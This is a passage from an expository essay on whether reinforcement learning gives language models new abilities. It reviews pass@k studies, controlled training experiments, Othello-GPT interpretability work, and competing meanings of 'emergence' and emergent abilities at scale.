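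The usual training method helps to explain the result. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization*, or GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the computer scores each attempt by comparing its reward *r* with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

A positive *A* makes an attempt more probable, and a negative *A* makes it less probable. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if every attempt fails, every *r* equals the average, every *A* is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts per group and a 2 per cent chance of success on each, about 15 per cent of groups contain a success. If the chance is one in 100,000, fewer than one group in 10,000 does.

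### Replies from other kinds of training

Cai and colleagues tried to overcome this limit. They gave a model 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond its limit, then trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them before applying reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. But training on a teacher's solutions is a small amount of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to widen a model's range. The result therefore shows that training can extend the limit, but not that reinforcement learning can do so alone.

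Other replies involve no teacher. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* cites the ProRL project, which reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that its base model had failed despite many attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the training objective and improved pass@*k* over the base model in seven of eight comparisons. In November 2026, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* reported that models trained on tasks with many steps, such as navigating a grid or writing code over several rounds, stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts grew. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of training might give a different result.

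The order of training may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found only sharpening when models had first learned from correct solutions to the same questions, but higher pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning came straight after pre-training. Order can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still found sharpening. Order also doesn't obviously explain the failures in *OMEGA* (2025), where reinforcement learning improved results on familiar kinds of mathematics problem, but accuracy stayed near zero on most of those that required a new strategy.

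### Varying one stage at a time

All these studies of ready-made models share a weakness, because outsiders seldom know what was in the pre-training text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. Pre-training covered problems with two to ten operations. Reinforcement learning never improved pass@128 on problems in that range, but it improved pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 per cent, provided that the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model had seen. Standard mathematics tests are well covered in ordinary pre-training text, which would explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion.

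Zhang and colleagues then kept the reinforcement learning fixed and varied the pre-training. One kind of story appeared in pre-training only in its simplest, two-operation form. When these stories made up 0.1 per cent of the text or less, reinforcement learning on harder ones failed. At 1 per cent, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning could therefore teach the model to solve harder problems of this kind than it had seen in pre-training, but only if pre-training had included enough of the simple ones.

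*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* used an artificial task in which a model shortens a string of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". The hardest problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the output limit, so the model needed shortcuts, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". Pre-training included no such shortcuts. The base model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 tries each, but after reinforcement learning it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

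*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* also finds that learning the shortcuts depended on pre-training. Models pre-trained on long runs of shortening steps later learned the shortcuts. A model pre-trained on data where such steps were just as common but less often consecutive learned far fewer. The base model lacked the shortcuts but tended to chain steps, and reinforcement learning could build the shortcuts from that tendency.

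The two views can both be right about a single training run. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5 per cent into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. The researchers describe those correct moves as nearly absent beforehand. But a move with a probability of 4 per cent would almost certainly appear at least once in 256 attempts, so someone using pass@256 would say the model already had it.

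Researchers disagree about whether knowing the parts of a skill is enough for a model to learn the whole skill through reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that reinforcement learning could combine skills a model had learned separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that it could do so only if the model had already seen some combinations.

An experiment from November 2026 suggests why results differ. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134, and the other adds three to the first digit, so 48213 becomes 78213. The models learned each operation almost perfectly, but none of them solved any of 150 problems that combined the two, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero and raised the third,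 Gemma, to 48 per cent. Qu later found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once before reinforcement learning began, so there were some correct answers to reinforce.

For one of the two models that had stayed at zero, a hundred worked examples of combined operations raised the success rate to 6 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45 per cent. Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, also rose from 18 to 48 per cent, so the training did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. Qu concludes that whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities depends on what the base model can do at the start. That starting ability is itself hard to measure, because some of Qu's models used the second operation correctly within longer problems but almost never when asked for it alone.

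### From small models to the strongest ones

The controlled studies used models with about five million to four billion weights, and Yue and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion. Shen and colleagues say that varying both stages systematically would cost too much at the scale of the leading models. Outsiders can't repeat the simpler before-and-after comparison on the strongest commercial models either, because their developers don't release the base models.

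Training that rewards only correct final answers can't reinforce a solution that the model never produces, and this should hold at any size. But a company that runs far more attempts will find much rarer solutions, and a better base model will produce more of them. Yue and colleagues gave their models eight attempts per problem in most runs, and found that increasing this to 32 raised pass@128. They left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with much more training. Their results are therefore poor evidence that today's strongest models can do only what their base models could.

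### Two models that gained unequally

Saying that one model has more latent ability than another doesn't help anyone improve the weaker one. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found a difference between two base models that does help with this. They gave the same reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which have three billion weights each. The models were trained on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models were poor at the game to begin with, but after training Qwen scored about 60 per cent and Llama about 30.

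Before reinforcement learning, Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working. It also set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama did. To test whether these behaviors mattered, Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on solutions that showed them, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did as well as Qwen or better.

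Solutions with the right habits but wrong final answers helped Llama as much as correct ones, while meaningless filler of the same length left it at about 30 to 35 per cent. This suggests that the examples did not help by teaching Llama to play the game or to write longer answers. When Qwen was given examples with empty reasoning, it lost the habits and performed worse.

They then tried to teach the habits in a way closer to pre-training. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether the writers showed these habits, and had a larger model rewrite both groups in the same format. Further training on 8.3 million tokens from the first group let Llama match Qwen after reinforcement learning. The same amount from the second group made little difference.

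Gandhi and colleagues asked which "intrinsic properties" let a model improve. The explanation "Qwen improved more because it checks its work and backtracks" passes all three tests. Researchers can observe this difference between the two models before training, changing the habits changed the outcome, and the explanation predicts that other models with these habits will also gain more. "Qwen improved more because of its latent ability" would explain nothing if "latent ability" meant only whatever lets a model improve.

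The evidence comes from two small models and mostly one game, in which searching and checking are unusually useful, so other tasks may depend on other habits. It also doesn't explain why Qwen already had these habits. The reason is presumably its training data, which Alibaba has not published.

### Is pre-training like evolution?

Some people compare pre-training with evolution and later training with what an animal learns in its lifetime. Both evolution and pre-training come first, take by far the most time or computing, and make later learning quick. Yue and colleagues point out that programs such as AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by reinforcement learning from scratch, but a language model chooses among so many possible word sequences that it would almost never earn a reward without pre-training. This difference supports the view that a base model's abilities resemble an animal's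 instincts, which a little experience is enough to bring out.

The comparison of pre-training to evolution is right that both give later learning a starting point, but they do so differently. *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, a post on the Alignment Forum, notes that evolution selects genes, which specify a brain that then does its own learning. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, as experience adjusts a brain. Because evolution works through genes, it is also limited in what it can pass on. According to *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, genes could wire a simple detector for cute faces to the eye, because the relevant nerve cells are in predictable places. They can't target a learned concept in the same way, because its place in the brain isn't fixed in advance. Pre-training has no such limit, since the next stage starts from the weights that store the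 model's learned concepts.

Pre-training is also learning from examples, and people wrote most of them. Lorenz traced an animal's fit with its surroundings to two sources, natural selection and individual learning, and pre-training clearly belongs with learning. A base model that backtracks in a proof has probably read many passages in which people did so, whereas a stickleback can prefer red males without ever having seen one. Gandhi and colleagues counted such passages in 200,000 documents and trained a model on more of them. Calling backtracking an instinct would discourage this kind of search for its origins, as Kuo complained the term had done in psychology.

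In one respect, reinforcement learning is the stage that more closely resembles evolution. The model produces varied attempts, the successful ones become more common, and a variant that never appears can't spread. But evolution also shapes how an animal learns, and the closer match for that is the choices developers make before training starts, such as the architecture, loss and learning rate.

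## What "emergence" means and whether the word explains

People who call an ability "built-in" or "latent" mean that it was there before anyone noticed it. People who call it "emergent" usually mean that it is new, but they don't agree on what kind of newness counts. The word has at least six senses:

| Sense | What the speaker claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arising from interacting parts | The whole has a property that no part has alone | A deck of cards can be shuffled |
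| Unpredicted | Observers who knew the rules for the parts did not expect it | Moving patterns in a simple computer simulation |
| Strong emergence | Nobody could deduce it from facts about the parts, even in principle | Consciousness, in some philosophers' view |
| Emergence by coarse-graining | A few higher-level variables predict the system without its fine detail | The temperature of a gas |
| Emergence by scale | Smaller models lack the ability and larger ones have it | Two-digit addition in GPT-3 |
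| An ability nobody trained for | It was not among the designer's goals | A shared computer that slows down at about 35 users |

A case can fit one sense of "emergence" but not another. Temperature is emergent by coarse-graining, but it doesn't surprise anyone who knows how fast the particles are moving. Addition emerged by scale in GPT-3, but if a developer deliberately filled the training text with sums, it would no longer be an ability nobody trained for. The philosopher David Chalmers discusses the slow computer in *Thoughts on emergence* (1990). Its designers made many complicated choices, but they did not choose the number 35.

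### Anderson, Chalmers and Bedau

The physicist Philip Anderson gave emergence its slogan with the title of his paper *More Is Different* (Anderson, 1972). He accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could reconstruct the universe from them. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at its tip. The laws of physics favour neither the pyramid nor its mirror image, and the molecule flips between the two about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of that rate. A sugar molecule from a living thing, with about 40 atoms, never flips. The symmetry of the laws is essential for understanding ammonia, but a chemist studying sugar has to start from the molecule's lopsided shape. Anderson also points out that physicists had every law they needed to explain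 superconductivity 30 years before they explained it.

Anderson's claim is about what people can work out, and it does not require strong emergence. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it can't be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the lower level, and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. A language model's output can't be strongly emergent, because anyone with the weights, the input and the random numbers used to pick tokens can calculate it.

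The standard example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, a simulation devised by the mathematician John Conway. Each square of a grid is alive or dead. At every step, a dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live square survives if two or three are. None of the rules is about movement, yet one pattern of five live squares, the glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Chalmers counts gliders as weakly rather than strongly emergent because they are surprising but follow from the rules.

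Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, replaces surprise with a more exact criterion. He calls a large-scale state weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rules and the starting conditions, but only by simulation. Another pattern of five squares, the R pentomino, throws off debris and gliders in all directions before settling down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the rules. For a lone glider, four steps are enough to work out where it will be after a million, so its path is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, although Chalmers uses gliders as his example.

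On Bedau's definition, a model's ability is weakly emergent if running the training is the only way to derive it from the data, the starting weights and the update rule. That may well be true of most abilities, so the label could be correct without distinguishing one ability from another. Berenstain's *Strengthening Weak Emergence* adds that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a much shorter description can capture them. This brings weak emergence closer to the coarse-graining sense.

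### Yudkowsky's objection

Bedau thought strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic". Yudkowsky extended the complaint in 2007 to the ordinary scientific use of the word. His argument in *The Futility of Emergence* runs roughly as follows:

1. A statement explains something only if it rules something out, so that people who believe it expect different things from people who don't.
2. "Emergent" means that the behaviour of a whole arises from the interactions of many smaller parts. That is true of everything above the level of quarks.
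3. So "intelligence is emergent" rules nothing out and leads to no new predictions.
4. As a check, we can replace "emergent" with "magical". The new sentence fits exactly the same outcomes, so the original told us nothing more.

Yudkowsky objects to "emergence" as an explanation because it would answer any question equally well. This differs from the complaint about opium's dormitive virtue, which was that the answer repeats the question. Yudkowsky accepts the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it. For example, nobody would accept "arisence" as an explanation of gravity, but we can say that gravity arises from the curvature of spacetime, because general relativity gives the details.

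The first premise is close to the contrast and prediction tests, and his critics mostly accept it. They dispute the second by pointing out that some properties of large things are not emergent even on the broad definition, such as a brick's mass, since its particles have mass too. This reply is weak because weighing more than a kilogram would still be an emergent property of the brick, which we can describe without a special word.

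The second premise doesn't apply to narrower definitions, such as Bedau's, which excludes the lone glider. But narrower definitions don't necessarily explain anything. If "emergent" means "unexpected", an ability would stop being emergent as soon as researchers got better at forecasting, even if the model stayed the same. That label fails the intervention test because it describes the forecasters. Bedau's definition describes the system, but only how hard the result is to derive, not what produced it.

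The most serious replies concern the third and fourth premises. Calling an ant colony's foraging emergent implies that no ant, including the queen, directs it. Similarly, "the model's arithmetic emerged" can mean that no engineer wired in a calculator and that no single unit does the adding. Someone could disprove the first claim by finding the calculator and the second by finding the unit. Calling the arithmetic "magical" rules out neither, so replacing "emergent" with "magical" loses information. Defenders also compare "emergent" with "recursive", a word for programs that solve a problem by applying themselves to smaller versions of it. Knowing that a sorting program is recursive isn't enough to write one, but it rules out some ways the program could work.

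These replies show that the third and fourth premises are too strong. How much we learn from the word "emergent" depends on which other explanations people believed. Two centuries ago, most people believed that life had a designer, so the claim that it emerged without one was informative. Hardly anyone thinks that engineers wrote a language model's arithmetic by hand, so AI researchers learn very little from hearing that it emerged without being designed. The same is true of the model's French, its jokes and its mistakes, so the word can't explain why the model can add but not, say, count letters. At best, "emergent" in this sense identifies a kind of cause, and Yudkowsky is right that people often treat it as a full explanation.

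### The coarse-graining criterion

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) proposes a stricter use of the word, in which an ability counts as emergent only if the network has formed coarse-grained representations that are responsible for its success at the task. Coarse-graining means replacing many detailed variables with a few broader ones that still predict what the system will do.

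Their main example is a fluid. A full description of a glass of water would give the position and momentum of each of its roughly 10^25 molecules, which takes six numbers per molecule. An engineer predicting how the water will flow through a pipe instead uses a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure, and the laws that connect them. Once she knows these, learning where a particular molecule is would not improve her forecast. In the paper's terms, the bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules. If the coarse-graining is good, averaging first and then applying the bulk laws gives the same answer as following every molecule and averaging at the end.

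Nothing in this example has to happen suddenly. Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, gives a formula for the temperature of a gas that makes the point clearly:

*T* = ⅓ *m*⟨*v*²⟩ (1 ± 1/√*N*)

Here *m* is the mass of a particle, ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average squared speed and *N* is the number of particles, in units that make a physical constant equal to one. The uncertainty is 10 per cent with 100 particles and one part in 100 billion with 10^22. Temperature becomes a better description as particles are added, but there is no particular number at which it starts to apply. Rizi compares this with language models that can do multi-digit arithmetic only once they are large enough. The comparison is loose, because the formula shows how temperature depends on the particles, whereas a rise in a test score comes with no explanation of how it depends on the model's parts.

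Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and hold that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them are met:

- *Scaling*: adding more parts of the same general kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description.
- *Criticality*: the system changes rapidly or abruptly at some threshold, and its new organisation calls for a new description. A fridge magnet, for example, loses its magnetism at around 450°C.
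- *Compression*: the system itself forms compressed representations and uses them to become more accurate or efficient.
- *Novel bases*: the system discovers a new "alphabet" of basic elements for encoding the regularities in its data.
- *Generalisation*: abilities that come from one task help the system with different tasks.

As some neural networks get larger, their error on new data falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Some researchers have proposed it as an example of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues disagree that the curve alone is enough, because simple statistical methods such as linear regression can produce it too. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard, who found that the peak of the curve coincides with a change in how the network's weights are organised.

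Complicated behaviour in a language model may come from its training text rather than from any new organisation in the network, a difficulty that doesn't arise with water. In physics and chemistry, complex structure comes from simple parts that interact in simple ways, which Krakauer and colleagues call "knowledge-out" emergence. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems, whose complex structure comes from complex surroundings or inputs. Nobody adjusted water molecules one at a time to make waves, but training adjusts every weight in a language model individually, using text in which people have already recorded much of what they know.

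This is why they think outward behaviour can't establish emergence in a trained model. A program may be useless until someone adds its last missing loop and then work perfectly, but the sudden improvement doesn't mean the program has reorganised itself. A model's "scale" refers to a huge body of text, a huge number of interdependent weights, or both, rather than a single quantity like temperature. High scores may also come from memorised examples or shortcuts.

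Behavioural tests can rule out memorisation, for example by using sums the model has not seen. But a model that passes might be using a single compact method or thousands of special rules that together cover the test, and its answers could look the same either way. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell which it is using.

### A model that learned Othello

Researchers have studied the inner workings of a small transformer called Othello-GPT in unusual detail. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

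Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, such as "C5", and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. Its first choice was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent afterwards. To check for memorisation, they trained another copy, leaving out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

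They then used probes to look for the state of the board in the network's internal activity. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from that activity whether a square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the model's activity until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 cases, the model averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked just as well on positions that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

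Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler form of the same representation. The model keeps track of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, and swaps the two after each turn. Once they asked about squares in those terms, a much simpler kind of probe was right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. They could also change a disc by adding a single vector to the activity at each layer:

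*x*′ = *x* + α*d*

Here *x* is the model's internal activity, *d* is the direction that stands for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on that square, and α sets how far the activity is moved along *d*. Moving the activity this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

This is a promising case of emergence by the coarse-graining criterion, because the state of the board's 64 squares largely predicts which moves the model will favour, without reference to its 25 million weights. It does not look like emergence by scale. In 2023 Hazineh and colleagues compared Othello models of different sizes and found this kind of representation even in a single-layer model, although it was stronger in deeper ones.

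Krakauer and colleagues still have two doubts about it. The first is that there is only weak evidence that the representation causes the model's legal moves. This seems too harsh, since both teams changed the representation and the moves changed as predicted. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats these interventions as confirming a causal role. But the representation is probably not the only cause. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes identifies the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it represents the whole board correctly, and that this happens more often towards the end. Changing the representation still changes the moves late in the game, so the model seems to use both the representation and some other method.

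The second doubt is that the model's knowledge may be a large "bag of heuristics", less compact than it looks. One neuron, for example, responds when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. A programmer would write one rule for trapping discs anywhere on the board, but this neuron's rule covers only a small part of it.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched systematically for neurons whose activity can be described by rules. In one layer, short sets of rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The team then disabled the neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs. For squares outside the centre, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier value in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76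 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the model usually has other ways to find the move.

The heuristics are evidence about how the model computes the state of the board. The board state could still predict the model's moves, just as temperature is a good variable even though the molecules in a gas collide in complicated ways. But the heuristics do count against the stronger claim that the model has learned the rules of Othello in anything like the short form in which people write them.

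"The model favours this move because it represents that disc as its own" passes all three tests. It explains why the model favours one move rather than another, it names something researchers can change, and it could have been wrong. It doesn't explain why training produced the representation. Li and colleagues have a little evidence on that, because they also trained a copy of the model on championship games. That copy made illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time, and the best probes were wrong about its board 9.4 per cent of the time. So the training data made a difference, but there were far fewer championship games and the players were trying to win, so we can't tell from the comparison whether quantity or strategy mattered more.

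### Whether the bar is too high

Krakauer and colleagues found the evidence incomplete for every kind of emergence claim they reviewed, including the one about Othello. Someone could fairly object that a definition of "emergent" that excludes almost everything people call emergent describes a different concept.

But these abilities may still be emergent by this criterion, although nobody has yet shown that they are. For most abilities of large models, researchers don't know whether a few internal variables would predict the behaviour. The Othello work shows that they can find such variables, at least in a small model. An ability that doesn't meet the criterion is no less real or useful. We can still say that the model learned it, or that smaller models lack it, and both statements are clearer than "it emerged".

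A better objection applies to another claim in the paper. Krakauer and colleagues say that we would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had "programmed" it. This adds a condition about how the property arose to one about structure. A pocket calculator's behavior can be predicted from the numbers on its display without any knowledge of its circuits, and they exclude it only because engineers designed it that way. The line between programmed and emergent properties is hard to draw for language models, because training rewards anything that helps to predict text, including arithmetic, whether or not a developer had arithmetic in mind. Othello-GPT was never trained specifically to represent the board, but doing so is very useful for predicting legal moves.

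It would be simpler to drop the condition about history and treat the origin of an ability as a separate question. "Emergent" would then mean that a small set of variables predicts the behaviour, although the paper gives no figure for how small. That claim could be false, but it is only a marker until someone identifies the variables. Once they do, the claim takes the form Yudkowsky always accepted, with "emerges from" followed by a testable model.

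## Abilities that appear suddenly as models grow

AI researchers who call an ability emergent usually mean emergence by scale, which they can observe without looking inside a network. For example, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit sums right less than 1 per cent of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8 per cent of the time, and the one with 175 billion was right 80 per cent of the time.

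Sudden jumps in ability were surprising because loss on ordinary text falls smoothly as models grow, and researchers can predict it well in advance. Any single task is a tiny part of what a language model predicts, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this with the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a whole season.

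Jason Wei and his co-authors called such abilities "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Performance on an emergent ability stays close to random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then rises well above it. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei later listed every example he knew of. He took 67 from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and 51 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects ranging from virology to professional law. Another seven were individual tasks, including three-digit addition. The last 12 were techniques that help only large models, such as asking a model to write out its reasoning.

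### A curve without a cause

The definition describes the shape of a curve but not its cause. Wei and his co-authors admit that there were "few compelling explanations" of why abilities appear in this way. They guess, for example, that a model might need at least as many layers as a problem has consecutive steps, and enough parameters to hold knowledge of the world.

Calling addition an "emergent ability" only restates the fact that the largest GPT-3 can add and the smaller ones can't. Size is a better explanation, since developers can change it, but it is not the whole cause. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM did better than chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and Google's older LaMDA with 137 billion did not. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggests that better training data or differences in architecture might be the reason, but nobody had tested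 this, because retraining such models with one difference at a time would cost too much.

People can also mistake a lack of scale for a built-in limit. In the Word in Context test, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. They proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. PaLM later did better than chance at 540 billion parameters without that change.

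### The measurement reply

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. They start from the smooth fall in loss. If a model has *N* parameters and its average loss per token is *L*(*N*), it gives the correct token a probability of about

*p* = e^(−*L*(*N*))

which rises smoothly as the loss falls. Now suppose that an answer is *k* tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of a point is

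accuracy ≈ *p*^*k*

For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A researcher who looks only at the middle column sees a model go from nearly useless to reliable, even though it got most tokens right from the start.

We can roughly apply this calculation to GPT-3's addition by treating each answer as three independent digits. Scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent then correspond to getting each digit right about 22, 43 and 93 per cent of the time. The improvement is still large but no longer sudden, because the last step covers a thirteenfold increase in size. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, includes no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows how accuracy changes in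 that range.

Short tests can also miss an ability. A model that gets one sum in 500 right will probably score zero on a test of 100 sums. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave models from the GPT-3 family many more arithmetic problems, even the smallest did better than chance. They also rescored the same answers by counting how many tokens were wrong, and the sudden improvement became gradual.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, where more than 92 per cent of the jumps that Wei had identified appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One gives a point only for an exact match, and the other only if the model's most probable option is the right one. That share would be weaker evidence if most tasks used those two measures anyway. In a more direct test, they scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. The Brier score adds up the squared differences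 between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others), so a model earns some credit for moving closer to the right answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks of different sizes to reproduce photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reproduce images seemed to appear suddenly.

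This explains the shape of many curves, and it passes all three tests. It gives a reason why a curve jumps instead of climbing gradually, changing the measure changes the curve, and the predictions about GPT-3 could have failed. It does not explain why a larger model gets more digits right. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that some reported emergent abilities seem to be illusions, not that language models can't have them.

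### Jumps that remain

The formula for long answers can't explain a jump on a question whose answer is a single letter. Wei and his co-authors had already judged scoring an incomplete explanation for this reason. Multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold, but smoother measures don't always remove the jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Performance stayed flat until the loss on ordinary text fell below a certain value and then improved, whether it was measured by accuracy, the probability of the right answer or the Brier score.

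*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported cases. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It is still unclear which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change in how a model works.

Even when a smoother measure removes a jump, the original measure may be the one that matters. An accountant, for example, can't use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that smooth measures may be chosen in hindsight, because researchers often look for one only after the ordinary measure has jumped. Some tasks, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests, have no obvious smooth measure.

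### Learning from examples in the prompt

In 2024 Lu and colleagues offered a different reason to doubt emergent abilities. Researchers had usually tested for them by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Models can often learn a task from such examples without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Lu and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments to separate this from what models can do unaided. They concluded that the supposed emergent abilities come from in-context learning combined with memory and knowledge of language. On their account, instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, lets a model use the same process when the prompt contains no examples.

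One general ability might account for many of the 137 entries, so they are not necessarily separate new skills. This explanation passes the intervention test, because researchers can remove the examples from the prompt. But it doesn't explain why large models differ from small ones. All the versions of GPT-3 were given solved sums in the prompt, and only the largest used them well.

Instruction tuning raises the same problem. In one early study that Wei and his co-authors cite, it hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only much larger ones, although another team soon got it to work with 11 billion. So the account replaces many questions about scale with the single question of why in-context learning improves as models grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) notes that most of the 137 abilities have never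 been tested for an internal mechanism.

### The same model trained hundreds of times

Nearly all of these graphs show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the same model is trained repeatedly with different random seeds. Doing this with large models is far too expensive, so they began with small transformers and two simple tasks.

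In the counting task, the prompt gives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and the model has to write out every number from the first to the second. Zhao and colleagues trained models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60. For the addition task, they trained models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They wanted to see whether a model had learned a method that still works on longer problems. At each model size, they trained 250 models to count and 200 to add.

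At many sizes, models with the same architecture, data and settings either handled the longer problems well or failed at them, with few in between. This made it easy to find one seed whose results jumped with size and another whose results rose in nearly a straight line. Even a curve for "the same seed" is a series of separate draws, because a seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes.

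As the addition models grew, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the average score and the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. The main exception was the step from two layers to three, when successful models suddenly began to appear. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task. In the counting task, models with only one layer were nearly perfect at the lengths used in training, but none could handle longer sequences, however wide the network was.

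The minimum size a model needed to succeed was smaller than the size at which most models succeeded. Someone who trained one model at each size would probably notice only the larger size and overestimate how large a model has to be.

An invented example shows how a gradual change in the odds can look sudden. Suppose that a model that learns a skill scores 90 per cent, one that doesn't scores 10 per cent, and the chance of learning it rises by the same amount at each step in size:

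| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of learning the skill | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Average score | 10% | 26% | 42% | 58% | 74% | 90% |
| Most common score | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

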